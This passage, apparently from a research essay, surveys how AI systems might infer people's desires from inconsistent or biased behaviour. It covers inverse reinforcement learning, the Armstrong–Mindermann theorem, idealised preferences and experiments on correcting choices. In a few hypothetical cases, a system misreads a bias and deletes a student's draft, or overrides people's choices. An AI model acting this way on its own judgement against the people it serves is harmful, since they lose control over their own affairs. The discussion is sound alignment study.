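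Vanessa Kosoy replied in a comment on Armstrong's post that freezing is correct by definition. If an agent has to design a new agent now, it is rational to give the new agent the designer's current utility function, because no other design would do better by the designer's present standards.

The procrastinator's own valuations support her view. Freezing today leads to one day of play followed by work, worth 3.20, whereas playing today and freezing tomorrow is worth 3.18, so the procrastinator would accept freezing at once. It wouldn't mind losing later play, because from today's point of view play in ten days is worth almost nothing. Armstrong's complaint that freezing destroys a source of reward makes sense only from the point of view of those later days, when, without freezing, the procrastinator would again have given play its full weight.

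But Kosoy's argument works equally well on every other day. Someone who hadn't yet frozen anything by Friday would want to freeze Friday's weights, which allow play on Friday. The argument shows what a person would choose for themselves at a given moment. A system acting for that person over many years also has to decide whether the weights they had when it happened to ask should override the weights they have at other times, and Kosoy's definition of rationality already assumes an answer.

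## Working out what people want from choices that go wrong

Pitis and Armstrong could combine a person's desires because they wrote those desires down at the start. A system that helps a real smoker can only infer her desires from what she does and says, even though some of her behaviour is a mistake by her own standards.

### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning looks for a policy that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Economists independently developed a very similar method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and find that they share a central assumption that people act to maximise their expected reward, given what they believe about the consequences, and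 that random disturbances account for the rest of their behaviour.

A system that knows people's preferences can predict what they would do in new circumstances, which it could not do by only copying their behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, so its records contain little direct evidence about how people would behave under a lower tax. Economists estimated drivers' preferences from the cars they bought under the high tax, and used these estimates to predict the effects of other rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its engineers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

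An observer can't work out the scale of even a perfectly rational person's rewards from her behaviour, but that scale is as arbitrary as the scale of her utilities. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch her in enough different situations.

To allow for mistakes, most researchers use a rule called Boltzmann rationality, or noisy rationality. The chance that a person picks an option is proportional to e^(α*V*), where *V* is the option's value to her and α measures how reliable she is. If α is 0, she chooses at random, and as α grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If α is 1 and one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, she picks it about 73% of the time. If it is worth 3 more, she picks it about 95% of the time, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a version of this rule to robots that learn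 from demonstrations, and allows for people who attend more closely to some features of a task than to others.

### Why random error misreads the smoker

Suppose the smoker buys a packet on seven days out of ten. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with α = 1 considers two possibilities, that smoking is better for her by 1 and that abstaining is better for her by 1. Each purchase is 2.7 times as likely if she prefers smoking, and each day without a purchase is 2.7 times as likely if she prefers abstaining. Together, the ten days favour a preference for smoking by about 55 to 1. After a hundred days at the same rate, the ratio is above 10¹⁷ to 1.

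A smoker may want to quit but still give in whenever she passes the kiosk. If an observer is trying to work out what she wants from her choices, more data helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out over time, but a bias that always pushes the same way only makes the observer surer of the wrong answer as the data grows.

### A model that allows for temptation

Evans and colleagues therefore built a program that considers many possible people. They differ in how much they like each restaurant, which ones they believe are open, how steeply they discount the future, how much random error they make, and whether they are time-consistent, naive or sophisticated. The program calculates how likely each possible person would be to take the observed walk. It then assigns more probability to those who would probably have taken it and less to the others.

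Alice, the naive walker, sets off for the vegetarian café and ends up in the doughnut shop. In the model, each restaurant provides some utility on arrival and some one step later. In this example, a doughnut is worth 6 on arrival and −4 afterwards, a total of 2, and the café is worth nothing on arrival and *x* afterwards. The shop is three steps from the start and the café six, and Alice discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1. At the start, the doughnut is worth 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.7 to her and the café *x*/8, so she heads for the café only if *x* is above 5.6. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the café *x*/5, so she gives in only if *x* is below 20. Her walk is therefore evidence that she values the café more than the doughnut, though not enormously more. An observer who ignores temptation would have to treat either the first or second half of her walk as a mistake.

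The program also allows for false beliefs, such as the belief that a closed noodle shop is open. Someone who walks past the shop reveals something about their taste for noodles only if they thought it was open.

Evans and colleagues then gave the program three episodes in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. Under a model without time inconsistency, the person prefers doughnuts and the trip to the café is an error. The 0.59 would be higher if the program started with a lower probability of large random errors.

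To check whether these inferences were reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make the same judgements. In one experiment, 120 people saw two earlier walks that suggested the walker liked the café, and then saw either Alice's walk or the detour that Beth, the sophisticated walker, took around the shop. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without any background and wrote their own explanations. The three most common types of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest. Both the people and the program rated false beliefs and simple preferences above time inconsistency, which explains a single walk only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

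The three-episode experiment gave weaker support. Of 50 people, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, with a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split. This figure isn't directly comparable with the program's 0.59, which is a degree of confidence rather than a share of people. The result suggests that people don't simply count choices, because if they did, nearly everyone would have answered "doughnuts". It can't show that either the people or the program were right, since the walker was a figure on a map and had no real preferences.

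A system that assumes the wrong bias can also do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student has underestimated how long the work would take. A system that attributed the behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

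### Any desires can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a system can't avoid this by inferring biases and desires together from behaviour alone, without assuming either. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. The planner contains all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy and has to infer both parts from it.

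Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. So the smoker's behaviour is compatible with any desires, if we can assume that she is bad enough at pursuing them.

The table shows five planner–reward pairs that all fit the smoker. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first three degenerate.

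| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and produces her actual behaviour | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants everything she does, lapses included |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does is the worst thing she could do |
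| Pursues rewards, with a bias towards the present | Positive for health, and for cigarettes to a lesser extent | She wants to quit and sometimes gives in |
| Does the opposite of the planner above | Negative for health, and for cigarettes to a lesser extent | She wants to be ill and is bad at it |

The last row reverses the row above it. An anti-rational planner reverses the sign of its reward function and then acts as the ordinary planner would. If the sign has already been reversed, the anti-rational planner behaves exactly as the ordinary planner does with the original reward function.

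Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more observations can't help. This also limits what evidence could distinguish a lapse from a preference. If the smoker says she regrets the cigarette or pays a friend to hide the packet, those actions are also behaviour, and an anti-rational planner with reversed desires would produce them too.

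A system that can't tell these pairs apart risks doing serious harm. Suppose it can lock up the packet or hand it over, and locking it up is better for her by 10 under one reward function and worse by 10 under the reversed one. Tossing a coin loses 5 on average either way, and favouring one action loses more than 5 on average if the other action is actually better. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the system does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it possibly could.

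### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a general preference for simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Scientists usually use this preference to choose among theories that fit the same data, and it seems to count against a planner that tries to get ill and fails, because such a planner seems needlessly complicated.

They measure the complexity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the smoker's behaviour is a million characters long. Any pair that fits her behaviour becomes a program that reproduces it once we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than a million characters. The first degenerate pair is only slightly longer than that, because it consists of little more than the program for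 her behaviour and a reward of 0. The other two also need only a few extra instructions, so all three are close to the shortest possible length. The reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, since it adds only two minus signs.

The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stood for the sensible pair, but designing it would require already knowing which pair that was. Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold if slow programs count as more complex. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would rule out the three degenerate pairs but still allow mixtures of them.

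They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A description of a person's biases has to include how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify such details and which of them count as errors, and the errors can't be identified from behaviour alone.

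NIPS's reviewers read an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). One referee objected that the paper hadn't justified this assumption, but the authors' reply convinced the referee. Another pointed out that an imperfect reward function often works well enough for copying someone who is good at a task, but a system meant to help the smoker shouldn't copy her.

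Simplicity gives an observer no reason to choose the sensible pair, whether or not the conjecture is true. If it is true, a preference for simplicity would lead the observer away from the sensible pair, and if it is false, that pair is roughly tied with the degenerate ones. The reversed pair remains a possible explanation in both cases.

A more promising reply is that we can study people's brains as well as their behaviour, because a brain may contain something that corresponds to desires. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, we could read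 the code to see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called when those chances were high or low.

This works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean. Nobody has labelled the parts of a brain, so someone has to decide which patterns of activity count as wanting something and which count as errors in pursuing it. Evidence from the brain could rule out some explanations that fit all of Alice's behaviour, but interpreting that evidence also requires assumptions about what a desire is.

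### When the planner is known but the desires are not

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer may be unable to work out what a person wants, even when the observer knows exactly how her desires produce her behaviour, including the shape of her discount function. They study naive, sophisticated and resolute agents that also make Boltzmann errors, in settings that always end after a limited number of steps.

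If a naive or sophisticated agent makes Boltzmann errors, how often it chooses each action shows how much better that action looks to it than the alternatives in the same situation. Skalse and Abate prove that its behaviour shows nothing more. Even very different reward functions produce the same behaviour if they lead to the same gaps in how good the actions look to the agent in every situation.

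The gym example can show this. Nora has the rewards from the original example. Petra enjoys having a membership card, slightly dislikes exercise, and gets little benefit from it. Both are naive and discount hyperbolically with *k* = 1.

| | Nora | Petra |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −2 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 2 |
| Advantage of buying over going home | 1 | 1 |
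| Advantage of exercising over going home, at the door | −1 | −1 |
| The same advantage with consistent discounting, γ = 0.9 | 11 | −0.2 |

If α is 1, Nora and Petra each buy a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, turn back at the door 73% of the time, so an observer could never tell them apart by their behaviour. But Nora plans to exercise and fails, while Petra never planned to exercise and is happy with her membership card. If they discounted consistently with γ = 0.9, Nora ought to go in and Petra ought to go home, so a system that pushed both of them to go in would help only Nora.

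Skalse and Abate show that this example is typical. In nearly every setting of this kind, for any reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but makes a different policy best under consistent discounting. This holds for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. The theorem exempts only the case where the consistent discount factor equals the weight the agent gives the next step, which is 0.5 for Nora and Petra. Even then, another theorem shows that the problem arises in some settings, including the gym. With γ = 0.5, Nora should go straight home and Petra should buy the card.

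These theorems concern behaviour in a single setting, so the two women might behave differently in another. Suppose a gym gives them free membership and asks them to decide a day ahead whether to exercise, with no way of backing out. For Nora, the plan to exercise is worth −8 + 10 = 2, so she will usually commit to it. For Petra, it is worth −1 + 2/3, or about −0.33, so she will usually decide against it. A well-chosen experiment can therefore reduce the ambiguity Skalse and Abate found, if the observer is right about the planner. It can't resolve the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann found, because a suitable planner could explain whatever the women do at the new gym.

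### How people manage it

People constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Nobody who hears the smoker talk about her lungs thinks she secretly wants to be ill. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so they conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. Some are about what people are likely to want, such as that hardly anyone values illness for its own sake. Others are about planners, such as that adults are fairly competent at everyday tasks, or that sincere regret usually indicates a mistake.

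A system could use these assumptions too, which would give it good reason to reject all three degenerate pairs and the reversed one. The theorems therefore don't rule out a system that infers what people want as well as a perceptive friend does. But they show that someone has to supply the assumptions, and that the system can't verify them from behaviour alone.

People only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite research on Allais's lotteries in which participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Sensible assumptions can also mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty for not handing Jim over, so a system that treated guilt as a sign of a mistake would conclude that he really wanted to hand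 him over.

An observer could avoid relying on human judgement by deriving the planner from evolution. Many biases may be good shortcuts for a brain with limited time and energy, at least in the environment where people evolved. If so, the observer could work out what the shortcuts were for and treat that as the person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would be extremely difficult in practice and that it confuses a person's goals with what evolution selected for. Evolution may explain why the smoker likes nicotine, but we can't infer from that whether she wants to smoke.

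### Biases can reveal desires

If an observer does know a person's biases, those biases can make it easier to infer what the person wants. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, ran simulations in which a program tried to infer the rewards of people with various biases. For every bias except one modelled on loss aversion, they found at least one strength of the bias at which people's behaviour revealed more about their rewards than rational behaviour did. They had expected rational people to be the most informative.

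Choices that go wrong can reveal more about what people want, because rational people with different desires often do the same thing. If someone always picks tea over coffee, we learn that she prefers tea but not by how much. If she makes Boltzmann errors, which become rarer as the preference gets stronger, and picks tea 73% of the time, we also learn how much she prefers it. In a driving example from Chan and colleagues, a driver who plans well ahead merges safely whether or not he likes speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed tries to overtake and runs off the road, while one who doesn't care about speed merges. In a simulation with four possible sets of desires, watching the far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about which set he had. Watching the most short-sighted driver revealed about as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities evenly.

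These gains depend on having the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as if they made only random errors, the program's conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming random error. For the smoker, it might be enough to know that she is drawn to immediate rewards, without measuring exactly how strongly.

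All the people in this research were simulated, and in the most favourable comparisons the program knew the type and strength of their bias. Chan and colleagues used simulations partly because nobody can check an inference against a real person's true rewards. Their results show that a good normative assumption is valuable, but they don't show how to find one.

### Learning the planner from data

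Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They simulated people walking around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties, and trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. The task was impossible without further assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar grids, and then tried two additional assumptions. In one version, the system was given what the person wanted on 7,000 of 8,000 grids and had to infer it on the rest. In another, it was given none of the rewards but started from a network trained to plan perfectly, assuming that people are close to rational.

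Shah and colleagues tested the inferred rewards by calculating the best plan under those rewards and measuring how much of the available true reward it collected. The table gives the average over twelve kinds of simulated person. It also shows how often each method predicted the moves of one kind, the naive hyperbolic discounter, after the experimenters rearranged the walls.

| Method | Share of the true reward collected | Correct predictions of the naive agent's moves |
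|---|---|---|
| Assume that people are perfectly rational | 67.0% | 60.1% |
| Assume Boltzmann errors | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learn the planner from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 58.6% |
| Learn the planner, starting from near-rationality | 86.4% | 61.8% |
| Learn the planner without that starting point | 2.6% | 71.1% |

The last row gives a practical example of what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Without an assumption about how rational people are, the system predicted the naive agent's behaviour better than any of the others, but it learnt almost nothing about what people wanted. Judging the five systems by their predictions could therefore favour one that is useless as a guide to anyone's desires.

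With either additional assumption, the system did better on average than one that assumed perfect rationality or Boltzmann errors. However, the neural network was an imprecise planner, and the losses from this outweighed the gains from its flexibility. When the simulated people were perfectly rational, an exact planning method recovered 98% of the reward, while the learnt planners recovered about 87%. The exact method also did well with naive and sophisticated agents that made no random errors, but it failed badly with some of the agents that did.

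Both additional assumptions are also harder to justify for real people. The first requires someone to already know what the smoker wants in some cases, so that her planner can be learned from them. The second, that people are close to rational, is plausible when they are finding a way around a grid, but much less so when they are dealing with an addiction.

### People who are still learning

Some people choose badly at first because they are still finding out what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers most. They assume that her choices improve, so that the average amount she loses by not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero.

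Under that assumption, an observer can find out what is best for her simply by predicting that she most values whatever she chose last. Over time, someone who followed these predictions would lose hardly any more than she does. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that no method is guaranteed to recover her full reward function. Once she has settled on thrillers, she may never show whether she prefers comedies or horror films.

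The observer can learn more if the viewer keeps making Boltzmann errors while her estimates of what she likes become accurate. How often she picks each kind of film then shows how much she likes it, for the same reason that the tea drinker's lapses were informative. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in this case the observer can recover her whole reward function, apart from its zero point, just by counting her choices.

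The assumption that people eventually learn what is best for them is more plausible for choosing films than for buying cigarettes. Someone who has bought a packet most days for twenty years and regretted it each evening isn't getting closer to her best policy. An observer who inferred what was best for her from her latest purchase would recommend that she buy more cigarettes.

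## Replacing actual desires with corrected ones

A system could serve the desires the smoker would have if she knew the facts, thought clearly and made no errors of reasoning, instead of going by what she buys. Philosophers call these her idealised preferences. Economists have a similar proposal for people who choose inconsistently, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman named it "preference purification".

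### Advice from a better-informed self

Peter Railton gave the idea an influential form in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach who craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Milk would make him feel worse, and clear fluids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who starts from Lonnie's character and desires but has full and vivid knowledge of his situation and reasons about it without mistakes. On Railton's account, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want.

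Railton asks what the informed self would want for the actual person because the two have different needs. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a leaflet about dehydration, since he already knows what is in it, but he would want Lonnie to read one. Similarly, a smoker with perfect self-control doesn't need to lock her cigarettes in a drawer, but she might want her actual self to do so.

The adviser starts from the person's own desires, so two smokers whose lungs are in the same condition could get different advice. Railton thought a person's good must be something that would appeal to her if she were rational and aware of it. This distinguishes his view from one that simply imposes a doctor's priorities on her.

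### Can one adviser know every life?

Lonnie's adviser needs only a few medical facts. Someone advising on a career would have to know what living each possible life is like, and David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single adviser could know this. A person can understand some lives only by living them, and living one changes how the next one feels. Sobel mentions the life of an Amish person who doesn't know what the wider society offers. An adviser who remembers living in a city can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

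The adviser could forget each life before starting the next and then recall them all at the end. But Sobel doubts that someone who suddenly remembered thousands of lives would reliably judge any of them. The adviser might also see the actual person's life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people's temperament and values affect what they notice in an experience and how it feels. An adviser who keeps a shy woman's temperament may never appreciate the life of a performer, but if the adviser lacks that temperament, the woman could reasonably ask why this stranger's opinion should settle what is good for her.

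These objections matter much less for small choices. Lonnie-Plus can be right about the milk without having lived as an Amish farmer. For larger choices, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013) that a parliament of advisers could replace the single one. No adviser would then have to hold every life in mind at once, but the advisers would have to settle their disagreements, and majority voting could produce cycles, as it did with the three job offers. Muehlhauser and Williamson also point out that a system can use idealised preferences as evidence of what is good for someone without defining her good by them, in which case an imperfect adviser may still be useful.

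### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so his "extrapolated volition" is box B.

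"Coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky thought preventing an action should require less agreement than bringing one about. He also wanted the AI to consider how uncertain an extrapolation is, how far a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other, and how hard those wishes would be to explain to her as she is now.

Yudkowsky described a goal but gave no method for calculating it. The parts of his definition can also conflict. Huckleberry Finn wishes he were the kind of boy who would hand Jim over, so making him more like that person could lead him to do it, but knowing more about slavery might lead him to protect Jim. The result depends on how much the extrapolation changes his character and his knowledge, and perhaps on which it changes first.

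### Choosing the order of food in a cafeteria

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) define a person's welfare by what she chooses, without asking what desires lie behind her choices. Each choice situation consists of a set of options and some "ancillary conditions", which are features that may affect the choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant to how good the options are, such as when she chooses or the order in which she sees the options. Under their rule, one option ranks above another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

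The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler give the standard example of a choice that depends on such conditions, which is set in a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently, so any arrangement the director chooses influences what they eat. Suppose the counter has cake, fruit and stale sandwiches. Joe takes the cake or the fruit, whichever is at the front, and never takes a sandwich if he can have either. The table shows what follows if different layouts count as good evidence.

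| Layouts that count | Cake and fruit | Sandwiches |
|---|---|---|
| Both | No ranking | Below cake and fruit |
| Only fruit at the front, because the other layout hid the fruit | Fruit above cake | Below cake and fruit |
| Only cake at the front, because the other layout hid the cake | Cake above fruit | Below cake and fruit |
| Neither | No guidance | No guidance |

If Joe's choices under both layouts count, he sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, so neither ranks above the other. The director learns that Joe would be no worse off if she stopped serving stale sandwiches, but not where to put the cake.

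Bernheim and Rangel allow a planner to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left before crossing the road and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitor wanted to be hit. Similarly, if the fruit was behind a pillar, Joe's choice of cake is not evidence that he prefers it to fruit. But if he could see both foods and knew what they were, putting one at the front did not mislead him. Both choices then count, and the director has to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

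The planner could get an answer from a different rule, but only by sometimes overruling the person she is choosing for. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule that never judges an accepted choice to be improvable leaves at least as many pairs of options unranked as theirs does. They also prove that their ranking never forms a cycle, so a planner who follows it is safe from a money pump.

For the smoker, whose Sunday and Monday choices conflict, the ancillary condition is the time of choosing. Some people would trust her Sunday choice because she makes it at a distance from temptation. Others would trust her Monday choice because she can fully appreciate the pleasure only when it is close. Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking her which choice should count wouldn't resolve the conflict. If she answers before Monday, she is again choosing at a distance. Asking her which of her answers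 should count would raise the same problem.

For addiction, they do give a reason to discard one of the choices. In earlier work, they cited evidence that repeated drug use causes the brain's reward-prediction system to malfunction when the user sees things associated with the drug. If nicotine does this, the sight of the packet makes the Monday choice suspect, and the Sunday choice stands. This argument depends on the evidence being right, and on the assumption that the change in the brain is a malfunction rather than a stronger liking for cigarettes.

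Bernheim and Rangel also consider discarding decisions that people make bit by bit and keeping those in which they commit to a complete plan. They find that, under this rule, the best spending plan over time for someone with quasi-hyperbolic discounting is the one she prefers at the first moment, because only then can she still choose for the whole period. The result resembles the first-period dictatorship that Pitis wanted to soften.

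### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

Showing that someone has made a mistake is easier than saying what she would have done otherwise. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and asked what they would sell it for valued it at $7.12. Both groups could go home with the mug or with the money, so it seems irrational for the two figures to differ so much. But the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

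Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are easy to correct. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one, we can safely assume she would rather pay less, but there is no agreed ranking of cake and fruit. Sunstein and Thaler say they want to make people better off by their own standards, and count a decision as bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard helps the cafeteria director only if such a person would choose the same food however the counter was laid out.

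To test this, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's willpower. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose his reasons still don't settle which is better overall and, like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is at the front. He breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it, just as the woman torn between accountancy and music breaks none by tossing a coin. So the choices of an error-free Joe could still depend on the layout.

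A defender could insist that a rational agent must have complete preferences, so SuperReasoner would have to rank cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. But we couldn't know which ranking he would choose, and it would hardly count as a preference that Joe had all along. Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification assumes an "inner rational agent" with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. They point out that psychology doesn't explain how this inner agent reasons.

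Hausman replied that economists can attribute purified preferences to someone without believing in an inner agent. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) report in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that he regards such preferences as an account of what matters most to an actual person, which that person can accept or dispute. In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Structural rationality is usually understood to concern whether someone's attitudes fit together, however she arrived at them. We can apply that standard to Joe from outside, as we might check a witness's statement for contradictions. This avoids assuming an inner agent, but when two of Joe's attitudes clash, the standard alone doesn't settle which he should give up.

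The criticism applies less to Bernheim and Rangel's rule. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, their approach respects choice directly and needs no unverifiable assumptions about underlying objectives. Discarding a choice because a pillar hid the fruit assumes only that Joe didn't know the fruit was there. But the rule doesn't rank cake against fruit, which is the comparison Sunstein and Thaler's director wanted help with.

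Someone may still have to decide on behalf of a person whose preferences are inconsistent. Infante and colleagues discuss a doctor with an unconscious patient whose earlier answers about risky treatments contradict one another. A method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker estimates how far the answers depart from expected utility theory, corrects for this, and uses the corrected answers to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues don't object if the doctor treats the result as a workable simplification, which they call "regularising" the data, but they do object to the claim that it uncovers what the patient really wanted. Similarly, fitting one utility function to an inconsistent person can be a reasonable way for a system to reach a decision, but it gives the system little authority to overrule that person if she later disagrees.

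### Giving people more options

Sugden has proposed giving up the search for true preferences. Under the "opportunity criterion" he set out in 2004, it is in people's interest to have more options, whether or not they choose consistently among them. By this criterion, a cafeteria that adds soup to its menu and removes nothing makes its customers better off, even a customer who would choose soup on some days and cake on others for no good reason. Sugden has in mind people who take responsibility for all their choices and don't want anyone to sort those choices into real ones and mistakes.

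Infante and colleagues connect this to whom economists are advising. Advice to a benevolent planner naturally concerns what would be best for the people in her care. If officials instead work for the citizens, citizens may want them to respect their choices, even knowing that these choices depend on context.

The opportunity criterion gives the cafeteria director a clear reason not to remove the cake, but no reason to prefer either layout, because both offer the same food. It is also hard to apply to a smoker who asks a friend on Sunday to keep her cigarettes from her on Monday. She wants fewer options on Monday, but being able to make that request is itself an option on Sunday. A system that has to choose on someone's behalf also needs a way to pick among the options, which the criterion doesn't provide.

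### Do people want to be corrected?

Whether an inconsistency is a mistake depends partly on what people think when they see it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested this with lotteries that paid up to $30. They first showed participants six rules, including transitivity and independence, using coloured circles instead of mathematics. Participants who selected a rule agreed to let it determine some of their choices for real money. To check whether people would accept any rule, the experimenters also included the opposite of each one, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A".

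On average, about 85% of participants selected each real rule and about 10% selected its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck also report that 60% selected all six real rules. Participants then chose between lotteries designed to tempt them into breaking the rules, and those who had selected a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the experimenters showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices, and let them change the choices, give up the rule, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

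In 47% of the conflicts, participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule, and in 13% they gave up the rule. In just over a third, they still said they wanted to follow the rule but kept the choices that broke it.

Benjamin and colleagues studied 596 Cornell students, who made imaginary investments for their retirement. The same investment sometimes appeared in two forms, for example as a two-stage gamble and as the equivalent single gamble. If a student's answers differed, the experimenters showed both answers together, asked whether it made sense for them to differ, and let the student change either answer, both or neither. They invited some students back two to four weeks later to repeat the procedure, and 237 came. The figures below are for those who returned.

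| | At the start | At the end of the second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers to equivalent questions, as a share of possible cases | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Cyclic preferences, as a share of possible cases | 38.1% | 5.3% |

When the experimenters pointed out an inconsistency in these students' original answers, the students at first revised them 46.0% of the time. Further rounds removed many of the remaining conflicts, but one kind of inconsistency didn't decline at all. It concerned whether people should judge an investment differently because of outcomes that could have happened but didn't. Many people may think those outcomes matter.

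Students may also have revised their answers to please the experimenters. Benjamin and colleagues therefore asked about consistent pairs of answers too, and students changed those only 1.9% of the time. This shows that they weren't changing answers merely because someone asked. But the consistent pairs contained no contradictions, so the result can't rule out that students felt pressure to remove a contradiction once they saw one. In a shorter online experiment by Nielsen and Rehbeck, people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They may have made more slips to begin with, or they may have been more willing to defer.

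Both experiments support offering people a chance to reconsider, since many of them take it, but give much less support to correcting people without asking. A system that enforced every rule the participants selected would have overridden them in the third of cases where they saw the conflict and kept their choices. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that people who keep such choices regard them as rational, in which case expected utility theory may be the wrong standard for them. The experiments also used small gambles and imaginary pensions, so their results may not apply to someone who has to reconsider a cigarette while craving it.

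### Separating values from passing wants

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to using preferences to represent what people care about. A preference ranking looks the same whether it comes from love, advertising, addiction or a passing fad. Economists try to remove the bad influences afterwards, but Edelman and colleagues object that the ranking can't settle what counts as "full information" or which conditions are "ancillary". People have to bring those judgements from outside the ranking. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about inferring desires from behaviour.

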